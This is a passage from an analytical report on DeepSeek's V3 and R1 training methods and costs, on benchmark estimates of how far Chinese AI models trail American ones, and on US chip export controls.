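If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A correct answer therefore counts for more when fewer of the others are correct. When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a base model strong enough to get some answers right. V3's base solved 15.6 percent of the problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition at the start, which provided some correct answers to reinforce.

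DeepSeek kept the training stable in two ways. It capped how much credit the model could gain from making any one answer more likely in a single update, and it applied a penalty that grew as the model drifted from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. An older method, PPO, normally trains a second network of similar size to predict how well each unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO omits this network, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO's results, so GRPO's advantage was mainly that it was cheaper and more convenient.

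R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers. Its score on the AIME problems rose to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and words associated with checking one's work, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not given it worked examples of self-correction at this stage, but had already trained the V3 base model on a great deal of mathematics and code, including reasoning written out in full, so R1-Zero did not have to learn the habit from scratch.

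R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base and trained it on a few thousand R1-Zero answers that it had cleaned up to make them readable. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained V3's base again on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

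Training on the readable examples at first lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics exam, to 59.0 percent. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent, only slightly higher than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 scored 87.6. Most of R1's mathematical ability therefore came from the simple first training method, and the later stages made it a product people could use.

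### The $5.576 million and the $294,000

DeepSeek calculated both costs by counting chip hours and assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
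| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 total excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, except to the extent that a rental price covers the owner's costs. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, originally objected that the circulating numbers were "not yet true". A later note explained that this referred mostly to the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself. Many critics objected to comparing one training run with another company's whole budget, but few thought that DeepSeek had miscounted its hours.

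Allen told the House committee that the figure left out post-training and hundreds of earlier experiments. DeepSeek's table does include 5,000 hours of post-training, but Allen was partly right. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers from an early internal version of R1. The 5,000 hours can hardly include developing that version, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000 hours.

DeepSeek published no compute figure for R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues believed the omission was deliberate, because the figure would have shown that the company had more chips than its public image suggested. In a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek later reported that it had used 512 H800s, a quarter of the cluster it had used for V3, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. If these figures are accurate, DeepSeek did not need a hidden stock of chips for the reinforcement learning.

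R1's $294,000 training cost excludes the cost of V3, the model it was built on. Adding V3 brings the total to $5.87 million, which still leaves out the pilot experiments DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model, and the people who checked and rewrote training examples. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* presented R1's cost as a rebuke to the huge sums American technology companies were spending. But the low cost reflected how new this kind of reinforcement learning was, as well as DeepSeek's efficiency. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published the week after R1's release, Amodei argued that every company was still spending little on the method, and that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

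### The comparison with Llama

Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 405B model took 30.84 million GPU hours, about 11 times the 2.788 million that V3 took. Meta used H100s, the better-connected chips that DeepSeek could not legally buy. At the same $2 an hour, training Llama would have cost about $62 million.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the mixture of experts. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that is

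6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 11 times as many as DeepSeek's model. Dividing each model's operations by its chip hours gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour for both companies. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and network engineering therefore brought its restricted chips level with Meta's, which used 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek needed fewer chip hours in total because training its model took fewer operations.

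In DeepSeek's own tests of the two base models, V3 still outscored Llama on most tests, including a set of mathematics problems, by 61.6 percent to 49.0. Llama was ahead on a few, including one of reading comprehension, by 56.8 to 51.3.

But Llama doesn't represent the American frontier well. Its design was conservative even when Meta released it in July 2024, five months before V3. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the research group Epoch AI reported that Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and performed significantly worse, because it lacked many of V3's architectural innovations. The 11-fold gap shows how much a good design could save compared with Meta's by late 2024.

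### What DeepSeek spent in total

Patel and colleagues compared quoting the $6 million to treating one part of a product's bill of materials as the entire cost. They were confident DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Their fuller estimate was about $1.6 billion for servers, plus $944 million to operate them. They believed the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s.

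These figures are much less certain than the chip hours. They are based on SemiAnalysis's tracking of the chip market, not on accounts from DeepSeek, and SemiAnalysis said only that it believed the chip count. Amodei's estimate that the chips cost about $1 billion is not independent, because he took the count of 50,000 from reports of SemiAnalysis's work. He also warned that nobody could be certain of that count. The lower claim, that DeepSeek had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware, is easier to accept, because High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s alone were a large investment and DeepSeek also had 2,048 H800s in the V3 cluster.

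Even if the $1.6 billion is right, it isn't the cost of V3 alone, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer. The two companies used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training, and would go on using them for later models. A more relevant figure is the price of the 2,048 chips needed for the run. Amodei's estimate implies about $20,000 per chip, or about $41 million in total. That is about seven times the rental value of V3's training, and it excludes servers, networking and staff.

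The other large omission is the cost of experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two smaller companies, China's MiniMax and Z.ai, each used less than half of their research and development compute for final training runs. If DeepSeek followed the same pattern, its total research and development compute cost at least twice the published figures, or about $12 million, and possibly much more. Epoch AI also looked for signs that followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax used a larger share for final runs than OpenAI did, which fits this idea, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

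DeepSeek did not have to fund the development of every idea it used. Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations in V3 and Llama 3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. It therefore appears to be getting more expensive for a follower to develop its own innovations, although Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically.

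### Was V3's cost on the existing trend?

Amodei argued that V3's cost was "on-trend at best". He reasoned that a given level of quality becomes about four times cheaper to train each year, so a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less by the time DeepSeek trained V3. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which Amodei counted as another factor of two. On those assumptions, it would have been normal for V3 to cost eight times less than they did.

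Other estimates of the yearly improvement are close to Amodei's, which he called a guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes two. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Amodei's figure is not quite comparable, because he meant it to include better use of hardware. Patel and colleagues also cited an estimate of fourfold, but said Amodei believed the improvement could be as large as tenfold.

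Amodei's eightfold figure allows for about a full year of progress. By his own account, however, V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall by a factor *g* each year, the expected reduction after *m* months is *g* to the power *m*/12, which gives the following ranges:

| Fall in cost per year | Expected saving for an equally good model | Expected saving if V3 was worse by a factor of two |
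|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.8 to 2.4 times | 3.7 to 4.8 times |
| 3 times | 1.9 to 2.5 times | 3.8 to 5.0 times |
| 4 times | 2.2 to 3.2 times | 4.5 to 6.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.8 to 6.8 times | 7.7 to 13.6 times |

Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $20 million, that was 3.6 times as much as V3. At $30 million it was 5.4 times as much, and at $50 million it was 9 times. Assuming yearly improvements of three to four times and Amodei's allowance for quality, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost between about $21 million and $35 million. That range fits his description, so "roughly on trend" is a fair summary. Adding "at best" goes too far, because V3 would have been ahead of the trend if Sonnet had cost $50 million.

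The allowance for quality matters even more. Without it, a fourfold yearly improvement explains at most a 3.2-fold saving, and V3 cost less than the trend predicts even if Sonnet cost only $20 million. The allowance, a factor of two, was Amodei's own judgement of a competitor's model, though he considered it generous to DeepSeek. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, DeepSeek was unusually efficient. Amodei argued that it was not as good, because Sonnet remained much better at some tasks, including practical programming.

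Neither reading supports the popular story that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions. A four- to ninefold saving over a model from earlier in the year is impressive engineering, but the story implies a saving of several hundredfold. Amodei also praised V3's engineering as innovative and thought it significant that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost.

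### What outsiders can check

Because DeepSeek published the weights, anyone can count V3's parameters and see how it divides them among experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper by outside researchers who built new models from DeepSeek's weights, describes the same arrangement of 256 experts with eight active. But as Amodei pointed out, no one can tell from the finished model how many tokens it was trained on, so DeepSeek is the only source for the 14.8 trillion figure.

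The reported numbers are consistent with each other. Epoch AI calculated that 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a 55-day run would have used about 23 percent of the theoretical 8-bit capacity of DeepSeek's chips, which is a believable rate for a large training run. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the hours, the chips would have had to run at more than twice their maximum speed. This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek greatly understated the hours for its final run, but the calculation cannot detect a failed run that DeepSeek never mentioned.

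R1's method has had more scrutiny. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives the same recipe and the same main results. Other laboratories can try the recipe. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that DeepSeek's engineers had published another paper on their software and hardware choices. Peer reviewers can judge whether a method is sound, but they don't audit a company's spending or search its training data. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it said it had not added on purpose. DeepSeek's reports alone are not enough to establish how much those answers contributed.

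The published costs are therefore best read as marginal costs. A company that already had DeepSeek's staff, chips, software and experimental results could have trained V3 again for about $5.6 million and turned it into R1 for another $300,000. The fast-follower account depends instead on the cost of getting into that position. Only outsiders have estimated that cost for DeepSeek, and their estimates run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

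## Benchmark measurements of the gap

Between 2023 and 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from zero to 14 months, and some were percentages instead. The gap changed over those years, but much of the disagreement comes from the tests. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A model that answers school mathematics questions as well as its rival may be much worse at repairing software, so the measured gap depends on which tasks the tester chose.

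### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners may need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It treats each model as having a single level of capability, and each benchmark as having a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

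score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *s* its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

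Epoch converted scores into a lag by finding, for each day, the most recent leading American model that the best Chinese model had matched or beaten, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was again above its average.

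Epoch AI separately found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average from January to May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights, so this measure is close to a comparison of China with America.

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which Epoch compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart,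 so this comparison supports a lag of more than eight months.

### Where R1 stood against o1

DeepSeek presented R1 as roughly equal to o1, and the benchmark scores published at the time supported that. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, describes the two as broadly at parity in mathematical and scientific reasoning. Epoch's index covers a wider range of tests. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, R1 scored 139.72 and o1 scored 142.67, a difference of 2.95 points. The frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the difference was worth

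2.95 / 14 ≈ 0.21 years

or about two and a half months of progress. The 90 percent ranges, 137.3 to 140.8 for R1 and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1, just fail to overlap, so o1 was probably the better model.

Both scores have to come from the same snapshot because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. In the December 2025 data, R1 had 139.33 points and o1 had 142.28, again a difference of 2.95. Mixing o1's newer score with R1's older one would have widened the gap to 3.34 points, or by about ten days.

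The two-and-a-half-month distance between the two models is not quite the same as R1's lag. Epoch's trend line for the frontier reached R1's level in mid-November 2024, which gives a lag of 2.2 months before DeepSeek released R1. o1 was above that line because it was unusually good for its date. Counting instead from the release of o1-mini, the last American leader that R1 beat, gives 4.3 months. If one accepts that R1 matched o1, the lag is only the 34 days between their releases. All of these estimates are short, but the longest is nearly four times the shortest.

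Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a factor of two. In the same snapshot, V3 scored 133.1, above Sonnet's June 2024 version at 130.0 and slightly below the October version at 134.3. V3's score is uncertain by several points, but it does not support Amodei's judgement if the comparison is with the June version.

### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, runs models itself rather than collecting others' scores. In September 2025 it published tests comparing R1, R1's May update (R1-0528), and V3.1 with four American models. Of the 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance and the rest covered areas such as security and censorship. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber security tasks.

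CAISI printed many of the scores again in December 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. These are the percentages of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Better of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
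| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| Security challenges (Cybench) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

R1 almost matched GPT-5 in general knowledge but solved only a quarter of the software tasks. GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so the comparison is a poor guide to where R1 stood at its release. DeepSeek's progress after R1 was uneven. V3.1, released in August 2025, more than doubled R1's score on software repair and was 12 points behind GPT-5, but it was still more than 33 points behind in security. Kimi K2 Thinking improved only modestly on V3.1, although it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems.

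CAISI (2026) rated V4 Pro, the large version of V4, on a single scale of its own. It tested the April 2026 preview on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Like Epoch, it used item response theory, but it estimated the difficulty of individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gave each domain equal weight. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it eight months behind the American frontier.

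DeepSeek's own report had suggested a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated gap by about six months.

Two of CAISI's benchmarks were held out, meaning their tasks were not public. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. On a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2's visual reasoning puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and Opus scored 63 percent. V4 Pro was ahead, though, on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests.

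One explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily for public tests, either deliberately or because their training data resemble the questions. Epoch considers this plausible because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models with similar public scores. Copying answers from stronger models could also raise a follower's public scores more than its general ability.

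But the tests differ in more than secrecy. PortBench requires long work with tools, whereas a mathematics problem has a short answer. Every leading model also already scored above 90 percent on the mathematics tests. V4 Pro trailed Opus by 14 points on a set of security challenges that CAISI describes as public, though CAISI estimated that score from only some of the tasks. V4 Pro was probably both better prepared for familiar questions and weaker at long practical tasks.

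### CAISI's stake in the answer

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, and the Commerce Department, which oversees it, had an obvious interest in showing that buyers should avoid Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to test those models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the September 2025 results, he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

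As precautions, CAISI chose the benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also published findings that favoured DeepSeek. By May 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper to use than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September 2025 CAISI had found an American model that performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and was 35 percent cheaper.

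Epoch's index is a better check because Epoch is not part of the government. V4 Pro scored 149.2 on it, almost the same as GPT-5's 150. Epoch and CAISI also roughly agree about GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, while Epoch scored it slightly lower. These two models give no sign that CAISI exaggerated the gap. CAISI's choice of domains still matters, because cyber security made up a fifth of V4 Pro's overall score and American models were especially strong in it.

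### Turning CAISI's points into odds

CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and V4 Pro a score of 800. On its scale, each 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by 3. The gap of 460 points therefore corresponds to a factor of

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, its odds were 1 and GPT-5.5's were 12.5, which is a 93 percent chance. Each score had a margin of error of 28 points, so the true factor was probably between 10 and 16. In July CAISI described the same kind of scale as a tenfold increase in odds per 400 points, which would give 14 instead of 12.5. The difference is only rounding, because a threefold increase per 200 points is a ninefold increase per 400.

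On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro scored 44. Converted directly into odds, those scores give a ratio of only about 4.5, well below the factor of 12.5. The ratio is smaller because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro has a 90 percent chance of success on half the tasks and a 10 percent chance on the other half, for an average of 50 percent. Multiplying its odds by 12.5 raises those chances to 99 and 58 percent, for an average of about 79. The easy half adds little to the gain because V4 Pro already succeeds on most of those tasks.

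The factor is also an average across different skills. GPT-5.5 was far ahead in security and abstract reasoning, but only 5 points ahead on one science benchmark and level on one mathematics benchmark. A user would hardly have noticed the gap on exam questions but would have noticed it at once on a long software project.

### Percentage gaps

The smallest estimates of the gap are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put it at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, has published a series based on LiveBench, a benchmark of objectively checkable questions that its organisers regularly replace so that models cannot have trained on them. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported in July that the gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.

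The same article reported a gap of 9 percent for May 2026 and 6 percent for June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap was about 3 percent by October, the lowest on record.

Percentage gaps mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. V4 Pro scored 6 percent below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index and 37 percent below it on CAISI's scale, although both scales put V4 Pro close to GPT-5. The AI Index has compared the countries using ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and these ratings have the same problem. On rating scales of this type, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If the leader has 1,500 points, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and the leader should win 56 percent of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing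 the predicted votes.

LiveBench scores have a real zero, because a model can get every question wrong, but the gap between two models' scores can shrink even when neither has gained on the other. Suppose the leader's odds of answering a question correctly are always 12.5 times the follower's. When the leader answers 90 percent correctly, the follower answers 42 percent, a gap of 48 points. When the leader reaches 99 percent, the follower reaches 89 percent, and the gap falls to 10 points. Harder new questions would widen the gap again, but the new scores would be hard to compare with the old ones.

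Bloomberg's series is therefore good evidence that Chinese models were getting closer to American ones on LiveBench's questions, but it cannot show how long they would need to catch up. A 3 percent gap might take two weeks or a year to close, depending on how fast scores were rising.

### Kimi K3

The measurements differed most for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than V4 Pro. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. When K3 was announced, Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old and Sol was a week old.

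K3 did even better in Arena's votes. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with Sol in the general text ranking and came first in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) compared these results with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six- to eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

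Votes measure what people prefer after a quick look. They are useful for judging which of two web pages is more attractive, but much less useful for judging whether a long proof is correct or whether a program will fail next month. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had a similar weakness. scaling01 noted that 24 of them tested vision or work as an agent, and that none covered cyber security, biology or very long documents. Moonshot also left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

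Broader indexes gave longer lags, but the estimates varied. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scored K3 at 57 on its index, behind only Fable 5 and Sol. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from the dates when American models passed that level. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of this index. Using a preliminary estimate of K3's score on Epoch's index, scaling01 placed the model between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch later scored K3 at 157.3, which was higher than the estimate but still between the same two models.

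CAISI has published no overall score for K3, but it tested the model's cyber security skills with the UK's AI Security Institute and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which the leading American models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

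The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire took the assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in this field.

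This was a small, preliminary test of one skill, but a difference of 44 percentage points is too large to attribute to noise. K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same help from those models.

| Measure | K3's result | Approximate lag |
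|---|---|---|
| Arena votes on text | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Artificial Analysis index | Third overall | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch's index | 157.3, against 162.5 for Fable 5 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| American and British cyber tests | 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 76 | 6 months |

Epoch's figure is the most useful single measure of the gap because it draws on the widest range of tests and no developer chose them. For web design or hacking, the row for that skill is more useful.

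### Models that the companies had not released

All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test. Epoch warns that its estimate may therefore understate the gap, because leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models over safety, commercial or competitive concerns.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives some idea of how far public releases lag behind the models labs have internally. Anthropic announced it for a limited group of users on 7 April 2026, but its employees had been able to use a version since 24 February. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's scale at about 161. The first generally available model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April. If the version Anthropic's staff used in February was as good as the one it announced, this level of capability existed about two months before it was generally available.

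Correcting for this would add the difference between the American and Chinese delays to the lag, rather than simply two months, because Chinese companies also test their models before release. Outsiders rarely know for how long. scaling01 guessed that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month.

Unreleased models also expose a weakness in the usual way of measuring the gap. Most of these lags look backward, measuring the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so the existence of Mythos did not affect its backward lag. Anyone who wants to know how much time a lead gives the United States needs the forward lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. By extending the trends of individual companies, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview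 8.6 and 8.8 months after its announcement, nearly twice K3's backward lag. These forecasts assume that progress continues at the same rate.

### How the lag changed after R1

Several Chinese models can be measured against Epoch's trend line in the same way. In the table, the lag is the time from when the line reached a model's score to the model's release. All scores come from the 1 September 2026 snapshot.

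| Model | Release | Score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, preview | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.4 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.1 |
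| DeepSeek V4 Pro, finished | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.9 |

Every lag in the table is shorter than 14 months, which is how long China took to surpass GPT-4 and how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need under the growth rates assumed earlier. People who expected China to stay years behind were wrong about publicly available models.

R1 came out closer to the frontier than any later model in the table, and the lag then grew for more than a year. Uncertainty in the scores can't explain that growth, because the 90 percent ranges don't overlap. They correspond to lags of 1.3 to 4.3 months for R1 and 7.6 to 10.8 months for the V4 Pro preview. The lag then fell with Qwen3.7-Max and K3, and K3's range is 3.1 to 7.3 months. R1's small lag was partly due to good timing, since it arrived when reasoning models were new.

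Other measures differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch's figure for the average lag of open models rose from three months to four. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the gap between open and closed models in cyber security shrinking in 2026. The Decoder gives the institute's estimate as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. V4 Pro's preview had already been about that far behind in April.

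No Chinese model reached the frontier on Epoch's index, which combines a range of tests, in either the data to December 2025 or the September 2026 snapshot. In the later snapshot, American companies had released all 13 reasoning models that set a new record. K3 came within about 5 points of the record, but its entire 90 percent range was below Fable 5's best estimate. Chinese models did lead on some individual tests, including Arena's front-end coding votes.

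## Chip supply and the effect of export controls

After R1, the best Chinese models stayed roughly two to nine months behind the frontier on Epoch's index. The export controls may have widened that gap, had no effect on it or, as some critics argued, narrowed it. Their effect depends largely on which chips Chinese companies could get, which changed nearly every year.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

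The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Its October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS calculates the score by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and has links that run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

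The controls covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia just had to slow the links. According to CSIS, officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a 2017 chip, and thought a new design for China would take years. They didn't realise that Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of the A100's fuses to slow its links without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, needed minor design changes.

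Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't fix it until October 2023. In the year between the two rules, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though some of that came from chips with little use in AI.

The 2023 rule dropped the link threshold, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. Lower limits applied to chips with a lot of processing power for their area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under one of those lower limits.

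| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s, both directions) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Never |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Freely until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Under licence since the decision of December 2025 |
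| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | Never |

RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, put the H20's computing performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's, which matches the ratio of their scores. The H20 is much better for running models for customers than for training them. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic, and the H20 has fast memory. Lin and Heim wanted the government to restrict the H20 for that reason.

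The rules then changed direction several times:

- December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips. Reports of the plan had appeared in July, and RAND argued that the delay let China stockpile enough to keep making its own chips for a while.
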